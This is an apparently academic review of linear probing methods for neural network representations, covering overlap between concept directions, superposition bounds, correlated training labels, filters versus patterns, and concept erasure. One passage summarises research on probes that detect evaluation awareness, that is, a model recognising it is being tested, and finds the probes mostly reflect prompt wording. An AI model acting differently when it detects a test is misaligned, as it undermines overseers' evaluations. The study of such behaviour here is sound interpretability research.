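The choice of neutral sentences had a large effect on how similar the probes were. Contrasting the six non-moral concepts with a single common pool of neutral sentences, instead of a matched sentence for each example, raised the average cosine between their probes to 0.53. Each probe had partly learned to recognise that a sentence did not come from the pool. A high cosine between two probes may therefore come from the examples they share. All the probes reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, so these differences did not show up in their accuracy.

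The 0.26 is probably not an artefact of this kind, since the moral and non-moral probes used the same design. But moral sentences tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test emotional, non-moral sentences, so the common part could be emotion. The directions are also imprecise. He counted a direction as stable if its average cosine with the original stayed above 0.8 (an angle of about 37°) when the sentences were resampled.

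### Binding an opinion to its subject

Another complication, besides overlap, is that a network has to record which concepts belong together. A review that praises the food and criticises the service involves the same four concepts as a review with the opposite verdicts: food, service, good and bad. If the network represented each concept by a vector and added the vectors, the two reviews would have identical activations, and no probe could distinguish them.

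Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that networks solve this problem with a code called a tensor product representation. It has a vector for each role, such as "service", and one for each filler, such as "good". To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a grid of numbers, and then adds up the grids:

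h = good ⊗ service + bad ⊗ food

A reader can recover the verdict on the service by multiplying this grid by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the service role and 0 with the food role. The result is the vector for "good". A vector with these dot products exists whenever the role vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), even if they aren't orthogonal.

Zhang and McCoy fitted codes of this form to several networks. They tested small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. When the fitted code replaced the networks' internal state, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time on average. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the code explained more than 90% of the variance in three sentence-embedding models and more than 60% in three general language models. Probes calculated directly from the code were about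 as accurate as probes trained in the usual way. The sentences all followed one template, and the code may have missed much of the variance in the language models, so it is unclear how well the account describes ordinary text.

### A readout that ignores food

The vector that recovers one role and cancels another is an example of a general method. With T and N again for the service and the food (1 for good, 0 for bad), suppose the activation is

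h = Tu + Nv + noise

where u and v are vectors of length one. Let their cosine be u·v = 0.8, so that the two concepts overlap heavily, as Klein found for the service and food directions in the models he tested.

The obvious probe uses w = u. Its score is

u·h = T + 0.8N + noise

When only the food changes, the score moves by 0.8, which is 80% of the gap between good and bad service. To remove this response, subtract from u the part that lies along v, which leaves u − 0.8v. The product of this vector with v is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and its product with u is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Dividing by 0.36 restores the original scale:

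w = (u − 0.8v)/0.36

This score changes by exactly 1 when the service changes and does not change when the food does. In this simple case, Klein's procedure, which projects out the food direction before fitting the service probe, gives the same direction.

Removing food from the score makes it noisier. The vector u − 0.8v has a length of 0.6, so w has a length of 0.6/0.36, or 1.67. If the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction, it is 1.67 times as large in the new score, while the gap between good and bad service is still 1. For a general cosine c, the factor is 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.15 at a cosine of 0.5, 3.2 at 0.95 and 7.1 at 0.99. At a cosine of 1, the two concepts have the same direction and no weights can separate them. In a real network, the increase in noise could be smaller or larger, depending on how much of the noise lies along w.

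The noise determines whether this tradeoff improves accuracy. The table gives the AUROC for service when all four combinations of good and bad food and service are equally common. It includes the standard linear discriminant, which maximises the gap between the class averages relative to the spread within each class.

| Standard deviation of the noise | w = u | w = (u − 0.8v)/0.36 | Linear discriminant | Food sensitivity of the discriminant |
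|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

Ignoring the food improves accuracy when there is little noise, because food is then the main source of error, but reduces accuracy when there is more. The discriminant is a compromise between the other two readouts, and it responds more to food as the activations get noisier. Correlated training data can also make a probe follow a second concept, but food and service are completely uncorrelated in these reviews, so overlap and noise are enough to cause this.

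### Weights and patterns

The selective readout points in a different direction from the concept it reads. Its cosine with u is only 0.6. It also has a large negative component along v, so someone inspecting the weights might conclude that the probe relies heavily on food, even though food has no effect on its score.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) described this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which the signal produces in the data. A filter can put a large weight on a channel that contains only noise. A brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives a simple example. One measurement equals the quantity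 of interest minus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. Adding the two recovers the quantity perfectly, so both get a weight of 1, even though the second measurement is unrelated to the quantity. Whether to examine the filter or the pattern depends on the purpose. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where the signal originates, which a decoder's weights can't show.

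For a single readout, Haufe and colleagues' conversion from weights to pattern is

a = Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how strongly each pair of entries varies together. If food and service are uncorrelated and the noise is small, applying this to the selective readout gives a vector along u, as it should. If they are correlated, the result also contains some v, because praise for the service then tends to come with activation along the food direction. A more general version of the formula, which *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies to magnetic recordings of brain activity, also divides out the covariance of the targets. If it includes both the service and the food readout, it recovers u and v separately despite the correlation, again as long as the noise is small.

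The difference matters when inferring how concepts overlap from the angles between probes. In the restaurant example, u and v have a cosine of 0.8. The selective readout for service is (u − 0.8v)/0.36, the one for food is (v − 0.8u)/0.36, and their cosine is −0.8. Anyone looking only at the weights would see two nearly opposite directions and could easily think that the network treats good food as a sign of bad service.

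Moral concepts show a milder form of this effect. Reblitz-Richardson's six directions have an average cosine of 0.41 when measured by the difference between class means, which estimates a pattern, and 0.22 when measured by probe weights. He trained each probe only to distinguish one moral concern from neutral text, so the care probe didn't need to subtract fairness. This may be why the two figures don't differ more. If 0.41 were the true cosine between every pair of moral concerns, a readout of one that ignored the other five would have a length of 1.21, and so only about a fifth more noise than the simplest readout. These angles therefore do little to prevent a specific probe for care.

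### More concepts than dimensions

The derivation for two concepts extends to any number, as long as the target's direction isn't a weighted sum of the nuisance directions. In superposition there are more concepts than dimensions, so this condition fails if the researcher tries to exclude every other concept. In the toy network's pentagon, a readout for one feature can be orthogonal to at most one of the other four.

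The Welch bound states how much overlap must remain. Take n vectors of length one in a space of m dimensions and write their cosines in an n-by-n table. This table has at most m eigenvalues that aren't zero, and they add up to n, the sum of the ones on the diagonal. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues, which is smallest, at n²/m, when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives

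mean squared cosine ≥ (n − m)/(m(n − 1))

Liu and colleagues use the square root of the same expression as a lower bound on the largest cosine, because the largest cosine can't be smaller than the root-mean-square cosine.

For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between pairs is at least 0.03. That is negligible for any one concept, and a service probe with a nuisance sensitivity of 0.03 to food would pass most tests. But a text activates many concepts at once. If 100 unrelated concepts are active at full strength, and each is as likely to raise the probe's score as to lower it, their effects add up to noise with a standard deviation of about √100 × 0.03 = 0.3. If good and bad service differ by 1 in score, the probe can still reach an AUROC of about 0.99. A probe can therefore be accurate, and respond very little to any other single concept, while a sizeable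 part of its score comes from unrelated concepts.

A researcher can choose a readout's weights to remove its response to particular nuisances, but this increases its response to the others. In the most even packing, a readout's squared responses to all 10,000 directions add up to ten times its squared length, whatever its direction. The table shows the approximate effect of removing nuisances whose directions are random.

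| Nuisances removed | Length of the readout | Typical response to each remaining concept | Noise from 100 of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.030 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| 900 | 3.16 | 0.104 | 1.04 |

Removing a hundred named rivals barely degrades the readout, but removing 900 makes the noise from the remaining concepts as large as the signal. This supports testing a probe against a list of plausible rivals, since a probe can still be specific to its target against a list of realistic length. It also means that no linear probe can distinguish its target from every other concept in the model.

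Real directions are not random, however. Related concepts overlap more than unrelated ones, as Fong and Vedaldi's dogs and cats do. Related concepts are also the most important ones to remove, so the table probably understates how much is lost by removing them. The bound, however, applies to linear readouts. If only a few concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method can often identify them and discard the interference. Elhage and colleagues point to compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, and sparse autoencoders attempt something similar.

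### When one concept changes how another appears

So far the effect of service on the activations has been the same whatever the food was like. A network could also represent a reviewer who liked everything in a way that isn't just the sum of the two opinions. The simplest version adds an interaction term:

h = Tu + Nv + TNq + noise

The vector q appears only when both opinions are good. Changing the service from bad to good now changes the score of a probe with weights w by w·u if the food is bad and by w·u + w·q if it is good. Suppose w·u = 1, w·v = 0 and w·q = 0.5. Reviews with bad service score 0 whether or not the food is good. Reviews with good service score 1 with bad food and 1.5 with good food. A researcher who tested only reviews with bad service would miss the probe's response to food, so a discriminant test has to cover each value of the target.

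For the probe to be specific in this case, w must be orthogonal to both v and q. This is possible unless u is a weighted sum of v and q, though removing q adds some noise. The researcher also has to know that q exists, and training on separate examples of good food and good service won't reveal it.

Some evidence suggests that language models have terms of this kind. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on moral dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to give a dying patient a painkiller. If a dilemma were represented as the sum of its two concerns, its direction would lie in the plane that their directions span. On average, only 12% of its squared length lay in that plane, compared with 4% for the planes of other pairs of concerns. The remaining 88% may partly reflect something specific to the conflict. But he had only 20 pairs of sentences per dilemma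 to estimate directions in more than 2,000 dimensions, and estimation errors would also put much of the directions' length outside the plane.

Some codes leave a linear probe nothing to work with. Imagine a network that represents whether the food was good and whether the reviewer's two opinions agree, with one direction for each. Together these determine the verdict on the service, which is good if the food is good and the opinions agree, or if the food is bad and they disagree. Logicians know this kind of dependence from the exclusive or. If v is the food direction and e the agreement direction, the activations without noise are:

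| Food | Opinions | Service | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | agree | good | v + e |
| bad | disagree | good | 0 |
| good | disagree | bad | v |
| bad | agree | bad | e |

The two activations for good service add up to v + e, and so do the two for bad service. Any linear score therefore has the same average for good and bad service, so no threshold can separate them. If all four cases are equally common, every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. A network with a hidden layer could perfectly distinguish good service from bad using the same activations. A linear probe could also do so if the activations had an additional direction for "good food and agreement".

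Role binding can produce the same obstacle. Suppose the network keeps the two verdicts in a review separate by binding each to its position, with one role for "the first opinion" and another for "the second opinion", and separately records which subject came first. A probe can then follow the first opinion alone, but a service probe would have to read the first opinion in some reviews and the second in others, depending on the order. No linear score can do this. As before, the representations of a review that puts good service before bad food and one that puts bad food before good service have the same sum as those of the two corresponding reviews with bad service and good food, so a linear score must give both pairs the same total.

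Zhang and McCoy trained recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. Some did this without error, so their internal states must have contained all six numbers, yet linear probes couldn't reliably recover the number at certain positions.

A linear probe can also score well on a concept that the network doesn't represent linearly. In the network that records food and agreement, if food and service agree in 90% of the reviews, a linear probe that reads only the food direction is right about the service 90% of the time. But if the waiter becomes rude and the food stays good, only the agreement changes, so the probe's output stays the same.

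## How training data makes a probe follow a second concept

A probe can learn a second concept along with its target when the two are correlated in its training data. For example, restaurants with good food tend to have good service, most surgeons in collections of online biographies are men, and horses in photographs usually stand on grass. The probe can learn both concepts even if the network represents them along orthogonal directions, so this problem is separate from overlap between the directions, and some of the remedies are different.

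### Correlated labels

Suppose again that the activation for a restaurant review is

h = Tu + Nv + noise

where T is 1 for good service, N is 1 for good food, and u and v are directions of length one. Half of the reviews praise the service. Whatever a review's verdict on the service, the chance that its verdict on the food is the same is ρ. Reviews with good service then have an average activation of u + ρv, because a share ρ of them also praise the food. For reviews with bad service, the average is (1 − ρ)v. The difference of class means is therefore

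w = u + (2ρ − 1)v

If food and service agree in 90% of the reviews, the probe's direction is u + 0.8v, where u is the direction for service and v is the direction for food. When u and v are orthogonal, a change in service moves the probe's score by 1 and a change in food moves it by 0.8. Collecting more reviews of the same kind doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same mixed direction.

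Overlap makes matters worse. If the cosine between u and v is c, and k stands for 2ρ − 1, the food moves the score by c + k and the service moves it by 1 + ck, so

nuisance sensitivity = (c + k)/(1 + ck)

| Food and service agree in | Orthogonal directions | Cosine 0.5 | Cosine 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of reviews | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 70% of reviews | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 90% of reviews | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

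The correlation between the two labels, k, has exactly the same effect in this formula as the cosine. A researcher who measures a sensitivity of 0.8 can't tell from that figure whether the training reviews or the network caused it. To find out, the researcher has to retrain the probe on reviews in which the two labels are uncorrelated.

Methods that account for the spread within each class do better than the difference of means when there is little noise. One in ten reviews with good service still criticises the food, which is evidence that the food doesn't decide the label. With orthogonal directions and 90% agreement, the standard linear discriminant's sensitivity to food rises from 0.08 to 0.59 as the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.1 to 0.5, exactly as it did with uncorrelated labels and a cosine of 0.8.

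Klein ran a version of this model on simulated activations with 256 dimensions and uneven noise. When the directions were orthogonal, every ordinary probe's sensitivity to food rose from about 0 at 50% agreement to about 0.75 at 90%.

### When the target alone would be enough

A probe can respond to the food even if the service direction already sorts every training review correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training examples.

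In a small example, each review has two coordinates, one for service and one for food. Two reviews have lukewarm opinions of the service and lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). All the others have strong opinions of the service and the opposite opinion of the food, and lie at (4, −1) and (−4, 1). A probe that uses only the service coordinate classifies every review correctly, with a margin of 1. If the probe gives food the same weight as service, the lukewarm reviews are 1.41 from the boundary and the strong ones 2.12, so the margin grows to 1.41, the largest possible. The maximum-margin probe therefore weights food and service equally, although the two opinions disagree in almost every review.

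Only the lukewarm reviews determine the outcome, because they are closest to the boundary. Kumar and colleagues' condition for a probe to follow the nuisance is that the nuisance also separates the labels among the examples nearest to a clean probe's boundary. They show that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the target occupies a single dimension. The proof assumes that the target and nuisance have separate coordinates, which is unusually favourable for a probe.

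The result also matters for logistic regression. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that when the classes are separable and there are fewer examples than dimensions, a logistic probe approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero. This situation is common. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained logistic probes for 148 visual concepts on 100 pictures each, and every probe separated its training pictures perfectly.

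### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

Klein measured the effect in two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Besides service and food in the CEBaB restaurant reviews, he studied three pairs of target and nuisance concepts. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, the target is the person's occupation and the nuisance is their gender. In Amazon product reviews, the target is a negative opinion, and the nuisance is either a negation such as "not" or the writer's reference to themselves.

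For each pair, Klein drew training samples of 2,000 texts in which the target and nuisance concepts agreed 50, 70 or 90% of the time. He fitted 70 ordinary probes to each sample across seven layers. The probes included differences of class means, logistic regressions with various penalties, and partial least squares, which builds a direction from a few components related to the label. He counted a probe as equivalent to the most accurate one if the 90% confidence interval for their difference in AUROC stayed between -0.01 and 0.01.

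Klein then tested the probes on edited texts in which only the nuisance was supposed to change. For the restaurant reviews, he used CEBaB's rewrites. For the other texts, a language model swapped names and pronouns or rephrased a few words, for example changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Two language models judged every edit, and he kept only the edits that both accepted.

The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivity among equivalent probes after training with 90% agreement. The best AUROC in each setting was between 0.966 and 0.998.

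| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | Good food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative opinion | First person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Negative opinion | Negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

For some of the service probes in Qwen2.5-7B, changing a review's verdict on the food moved the probe's score most of the way from one service class to the other. Placebo edits had a median effect of 0.01 to 0.06. On reviews that praised either the food or the service and criticized the other, the worst of the near-best probes had an AUROC of 0.44, so it ranked reviews with bad service and good food above those with good service and bad food more often than not.

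Comparing the two Amazon nuisances suggests that the correlation in the probe's own training sample produces the effect. In the original reviews, negations are about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones (64% against 30%), while the first person is almost equally common in both. If probes picked up whatever naturally goes with a negative opinion, they should respond more to negation than to the first person. But after training with the same 90% agreement, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

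Training with 50% agreement removed most of this sensitivity. For the biographies and both Amazon pairs, the net sensitivity of the near-best probes stayed within 0.08 of zero. For the restaurant reviews, it still reached 0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Klein attributes this to overlap between the food and service directions, which have a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out in the net figure. The median absolute shift in a single review was 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits, although the placebo edits were also smaller.

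A probe's accuracy did not consistently predict its sensitivity to the second concept. Across the competitive probes trained with 90% agreement, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, so the more accurate probes were less sensitive in some settings and more sensitive in others. Testing a probe's response to the target concept didn't reveal this sensitivity either. In the restaurant reviews, every near-best probe responded almost fully to edits of the service (0.84 to 1.19), while responses to edits of the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across the training conditions.

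The study's main weakness is its edits. The two judges agreed only poorly to moderately, and they accepted just 86 of the 210 food edits. Across the two models, the sensitivities of the near-best probes ranged from 0.41 to 1.15 on all 210 edits and from 0.26 to 0.89 on the accepted ones. The exact figures for CEBaB therefore depend on the filter, though the ranking of the probes barely changed. For negation, two further language models rated 12 to 22% of the accepted edits as wrong, mostly because the edits changed the strength of the opinion. Klein had human labels only for CEBaB, where 94% of the accepted edits were correct.

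Each setting also tests only one named nuisance concept, with linear probes on two mid-sized models. The 90% agreement is close to the natural rate for gender among surgeons and nurses, but higher than in CEBaB, where food and service agree in roughly three quarters of reviews. By the formula above, a difference-of-means probe trained on the natural reviews would weight food about half as much as service if the two directions were orthogonal.

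The most troubling result came from an additional test on online comments, where the target was toxicity and the nuisance was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. When the two labels agreed on 90% of the training examples, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. Klein reports this only in an appendix because the judges rejected most of the edits, but the ranking doesn't depend on the edits.

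### Horses, red triangles and skin lesions

Backgrounds are an obvious source of correlation in photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how accurately a probe can detect a concept that never appears in its training pictures. They trained a probe for "horse" on ResNet-50 and collected 50 pictures without horses that it had wrongly accepted. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures without horses, and repeated the procedure for all 148 concepts. The first probes had an average accuracy of 81% and the second probes 74%, where guessing gives 50%. The average cosine similarity between a concept's two probes was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

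These figures don't show how much of the ordinary probe's accuracy comes from the background. The false positives were selected using the first probe, so the second was bound to resemble it to some extent. A probe for horses may also misclassify pictures of cows, because cows are similar to horses in shape and also appear in pastures.

A more direct test replaced the backgrounds with random pictures. In a separate set of runs, this lowered the accuracy of the ordinary probes from 83% to 55%. Some of this drop may have occurred because the pasted backgrounds disturbed the network itself. But the accuracy of probes trained to mark the object's pixels fell only from 63% to 59%, which suggests that the ordinary probes did rely heavily on backgrounds. A researcher who selected probes by their accuracy on normal pictures would have rejected the pixel probes, even though they were more accurate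 on the altered ones.

Correlations can also come from the network's own training data. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on generated pictures of coloured shapes, varying how colour and shape were correlated. When colours and shapes were independent, the concept vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the vectors became slightly similar, and when red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost the same. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours often had negative cosine similarity, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". The negative examples used to find the vectors resembled each network's training pictures, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the network's influence from that of the probe's data.

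This entanglement led to a wrong conclusion about the network. In the version where only triangles could be red, Nicolson and colleagues measured which concepts raised the score for the class "striped triangles". "Red" appeared to matter as much as one of the concepts that define the class, although colour was irrelevant to the label. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably wasn't using red. "Red" appeared to matter because a small step along its vector was also a step towards "triangle".

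Their medical example shows that the negative examples can determine what a concept vector means. They trained a network to detect melanoma, then built vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random skin pictures as negatives, the vectors for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using pictures without the feature as negatives raised accuracy to 60 to 75%, but then the vectors for opposite features became similar. The vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for irregular structures, and zero or less with those for all other concepts.

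The likely reason is that both vectors had the same negatives. Pictures with regular vessels differ from pictures without vessels in both the presence of vessels and their regularity. Pictures with irregular vessels share the first difference, so both vectors partly detect vessels of any kind. Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes showed the same effect when several concepts shared a pool of neutral sentences. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could explain the network's diagnoses. To isolate regularity, a researcher would have to compare regular vessels with irregular ones.

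### When the wording always matches the label

Researchers sometimes build a probe from prompts they write themselves, with one wording for each class, so the wording matches the label in every example. In the formula for the difference of means, ρ is then 1 and the direction is u + v, where v is every difference between the two wordings other than the concept.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a prompt is part of a test rather than ordinary use. The usual probe is the average activation for prompts that announce an evaluation minus the average for prompts that describe normal deployment. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped the same tasks in each pair. In ten open models, two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine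 similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37.

Only 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all framings. Another 40% was specific to the wording of the evaluation prompt, and 32% to the wording of the deployment prompt. Adding tasks would not have helped, since a single task gave almost the same direction as the full set.

The wording of the prompts also changed conclusions about the models. Some researchers have used such probes to study whether larger models are more aware of tests, and two published studies disagreed. Noël scored four sizes of Qwen2.5 with a fixed evaluation prompt. Changing only the deployment prompt produced correlations between score and model size of 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

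Another problem with the scores was that the test set mixed two concepts. Its evaluation examples were artificial multiple-choice questions, while its deployment examples were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also randomly reversed the labels within the training pairs from one published study, so the resulting directions had no consistent meaning. These directions still reached 70 to 116% of the published scores, partly because the scoring method picks the best layer and ignores the direction's sign.

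The variance figures come from four models in one family. Noël found a similar pattern in two other families, but the figures differed considerably. He makes no claim about whether models represent the fact that they are being tested.

Noël suggests varying the wording. He estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine wordings, provided the models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. If the parts specific to each framing are independent, averaging over nine framings of each kind would cut their contribution to a ninth and raise the common part from 27% to about 78%. The common part would still reflect more than evaluation if the framings shared something else, such as a formal tone.

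### Balancing the data

A known correlation can be removed from the training set, but this requires a label for the nuisance on every example and enough examples in which target and nuisance disagree. In a set of 2,000 reviews with 90% agreement, for example, 900 might praise both food and service, 900 might criticise both, and each mixed combination might have only 100. Keeping 100 reviews from each of the four groups gives a balanced set of 400 but discards the other 1,600. Giving the groups equal weight uses all the reviews and, in the simple model, estimates the service direction as precisely as 720 balanced reviews would.

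Balancing becomes difficult with many nuisances. One target and three nuisances have 16 combinations of labels, and one target and ten nuisances have 2,048, more than there are reviews in Klein's training samples. An option that needs less data is to train only on examples where the nuisance has a single value, such as reviews with bad food. Kumar and colleagues use probes trained this way as a clean standard, comparing their accuracy with an ordinary probe's on examples where target and nuisance disagree. But training only on reviews with bad food gives no information about how good food might change the representation of service.

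Balanced data also don't change the effect of overlap, and equal numbers overall don't guarantee balance among the examples nearest to the boundary. Kumar and colleagues' theorem depends on those examples, so a maximum-margin probe could still use the food.

Edited pairs address this problem better. Suppose each training review has a partner with the opposite opinion of the food and the same opinion of the service. In the example with the lukewarm reviews, the partners would add points at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the maximum-margin probe would give the food no weight. Kumar and colleagues recommend this approach, known as counterfactual data augmentation, but point out that the edits must be varied enough to cover every aspect of the nuisance. Klein's rejected edits show that it is also hard to change one opinion without changing anything else.

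### Giving the classifier the nuisance label

Conditional probing measures what the activations add to a baseline. It keeps the correlated data but gives the classifier the nuisance concept as an extra input. For the reviews, a researcher would compare a classifier trained on the food label alone with one trained on both the food label and the activations. With 90% agreement between the labels, the food label alone reduces the uncertainty about the service from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so only a further reduction counts as information from the activations.

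A researcher can also drop the food label after training and use the second classifier's weights on the activations as a probe. In the simple model with equally strong noise in every direction, the best weights lie along u, whatever the correlation. The food label already contains all the information about the service that the food provides, so reading the food from the activations too would not improve the classifier's predictions.

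This readout still responds to the food if u and v overlap. A penalty on large weights also weakens the result, because it favors splitting the weight for food between the label and the activations. The researcher also needs accurate food labels, because a classifier given noisy labels can compensate for their errors by using information about the food in the activations.

### Choosing a probe on conflict cases

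Researchers usually train many probes and keep the most accurate. Klein tested keeping the probe with the best AUROC on conflict cases instead, which are the examples where target and nuisance disagree. This method needs nuisance labels on the development data (the examples set aside for choosing between probes) but no edited texts. The table shows the nuisance sensitivity of the chosen probe in Qwen2.5-7B when target and nuisance agree in 90% of the training examples. In the last column, the candidates also include probes trained after the nuisance direction was removed.

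| Target and nuisance | Most accurate | Best on conflict cases | Best on conflict cases, more candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Negative opinion, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Negative opinion, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

In both models, average AUROC fell by at most 0.012 with the ordinary candidates and by at most 0.007 with the larger set. These losses are small, but the method can only choose among the candidate probes, so if all of them follow the food, the one it chooses will too.

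The criterion also can't rule out a score that only measures bad food. Such a score would rank the conflict cases perfectly, because bad food always comes with good service in them. Klein therefore treats the result as a stress test and not as a measure of specificity.

### Removing the nuisance direction before training

The additional candidates came from Klein's procedure, which projects out the nuisance direction before fitting a logistic probe. It helped most in the restaurant reviews. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the logistic probe's food sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.34. For gender, it reduced the sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 without a measurable loss of accuracy.

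The procedure works only if the estimated nuisance direction has no component of the target. With 90% agreement, the difference between all reviews with good food and all reviews with bad food is v + 0.8u, which includes the service direction u. If u and v are orthogonal, projecting out this difference leaves the probe with only u − 0.8v. Its sensitivity to food changes from 0.8 to −0.8, so it responds to food as strongly as before, but good food now lowers its service score.

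Klein avoids this by comparing good and bad food only among reviews with the same opinion of the service. In the simple model, this gives exactly v. He needs labels for both concepts and enough reviews where the two conflict to estimate the averages. Even then, a sensitivity of 0.34 remains in CEBaB, which shows that real opinions about food are not confined to the directions he removed.

Kumar and colleagues tested null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a probe for an unwanted concept and removes the direction it finds. They started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so a correct removal should have left their accuracy unchanged. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words. After enough steps, this classifier did no better than guessing at every nonzero correlation tested between negation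 and contradiction, because each negation probe had also picked up directions that the main task needed. LEACE, a more recent erasure method, uses a direct formula instead of repeated probes.

### Predicting the activations from the concepts

An encoding probe predicts activations from features, the reverse of the usual direction. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) uses one to reconstruct the activations of language models, and Klein cites the paper for the effect of correlated features on probe readings. For the reviews, a researcher can apply the basic idea with ordinary linear regression, fitting each entry of the activation as a weighted sum of the service label and the food label. Across all entries, the fitted weights form one vector for service and one for food.

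In the simple model, these vectors are estimates of u and v. Correlation between the labels makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, because the regression attributes to service only the difference that remains when food stays the same. When the labels agree in 90% of reviews, 2,000 reviews give the same precision as 720 balanced ones, just as they do when the four groups are weighted equally. When there are many nuisance concepts, regression is more practical than balancing because it doesn't need examples of every combination, as long as the concepts' effects add up.

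The regression describes how each concept changes the activations. If the directions overlap, the researcher still has to subtract the part of u that lies along v to get a readout specific to service. The method also depends on a complete list of correlated concepts. If the researcher leaves the food label out of the regression, the vector for service becomes u + (2ρ − 1)v, the same mixed direction as the difference of class means.

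## What happens to other concepts when one is erased or changed

Even if a probe tracks service and not food, the model may not use the information the probe detects. Researchers test this by editing the activations and checking whether the output changes. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) show why this test is needed, using the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a classifier can predict from one layer's activations whether the chatbot will refuse, refusal is decodable at that layer. But an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. To learn whether the classifier's layer affects refusal, a researcher has to change that layer's activations and count the refusals. The result holds only for the edits and prompts tested.

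*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, makes a related distinction. Even if a probe works on data like its training data and keeps working when researchers alter the inputs, neither result establishes that the model acts on the signal the probe detects.

An edit can also change concepts other than its target, and Harding's control condition is meant to rule this out. Researchers therefore measure how fully an edit removes or replaces its target (intervention completeness) and how little it changes everything else (intervention selectivity).

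### Editing along a probe's weights

Even when a probe responds to only one concept, steering along its weights can change others. Suppose again that a review's activation is h = Tu + Nv, where T is 1 for good service, N is 1 for good food, and the directions u and v have a cosine of 0.8. A service probe that is unaffected by food has the weights w = (u − 0.8v)/0.36. Steering along w until the service score rises by 1 adds u − 0.8v to the activation, which in this model is the same as raising T by 1 and lowering N by 0.8.

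The edit that changes only the service is u itself. Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns therefore applies to edits too, since the right direction for changing a concept is its pattern rather than the filter used to read it. Steering along a probe's weights uses the filter, which may be one reason it sometimes has odd effects or none.

### Erasing a concept one probe at a time

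Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, is the repeated-probe method that made Kumar and colleagues' classifiers fail. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects the activations onto the classifier's null space, which removes every component the classifier uses. A new classifier may still be able to predict the concept from what remains, so the researcher repeats both steps until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

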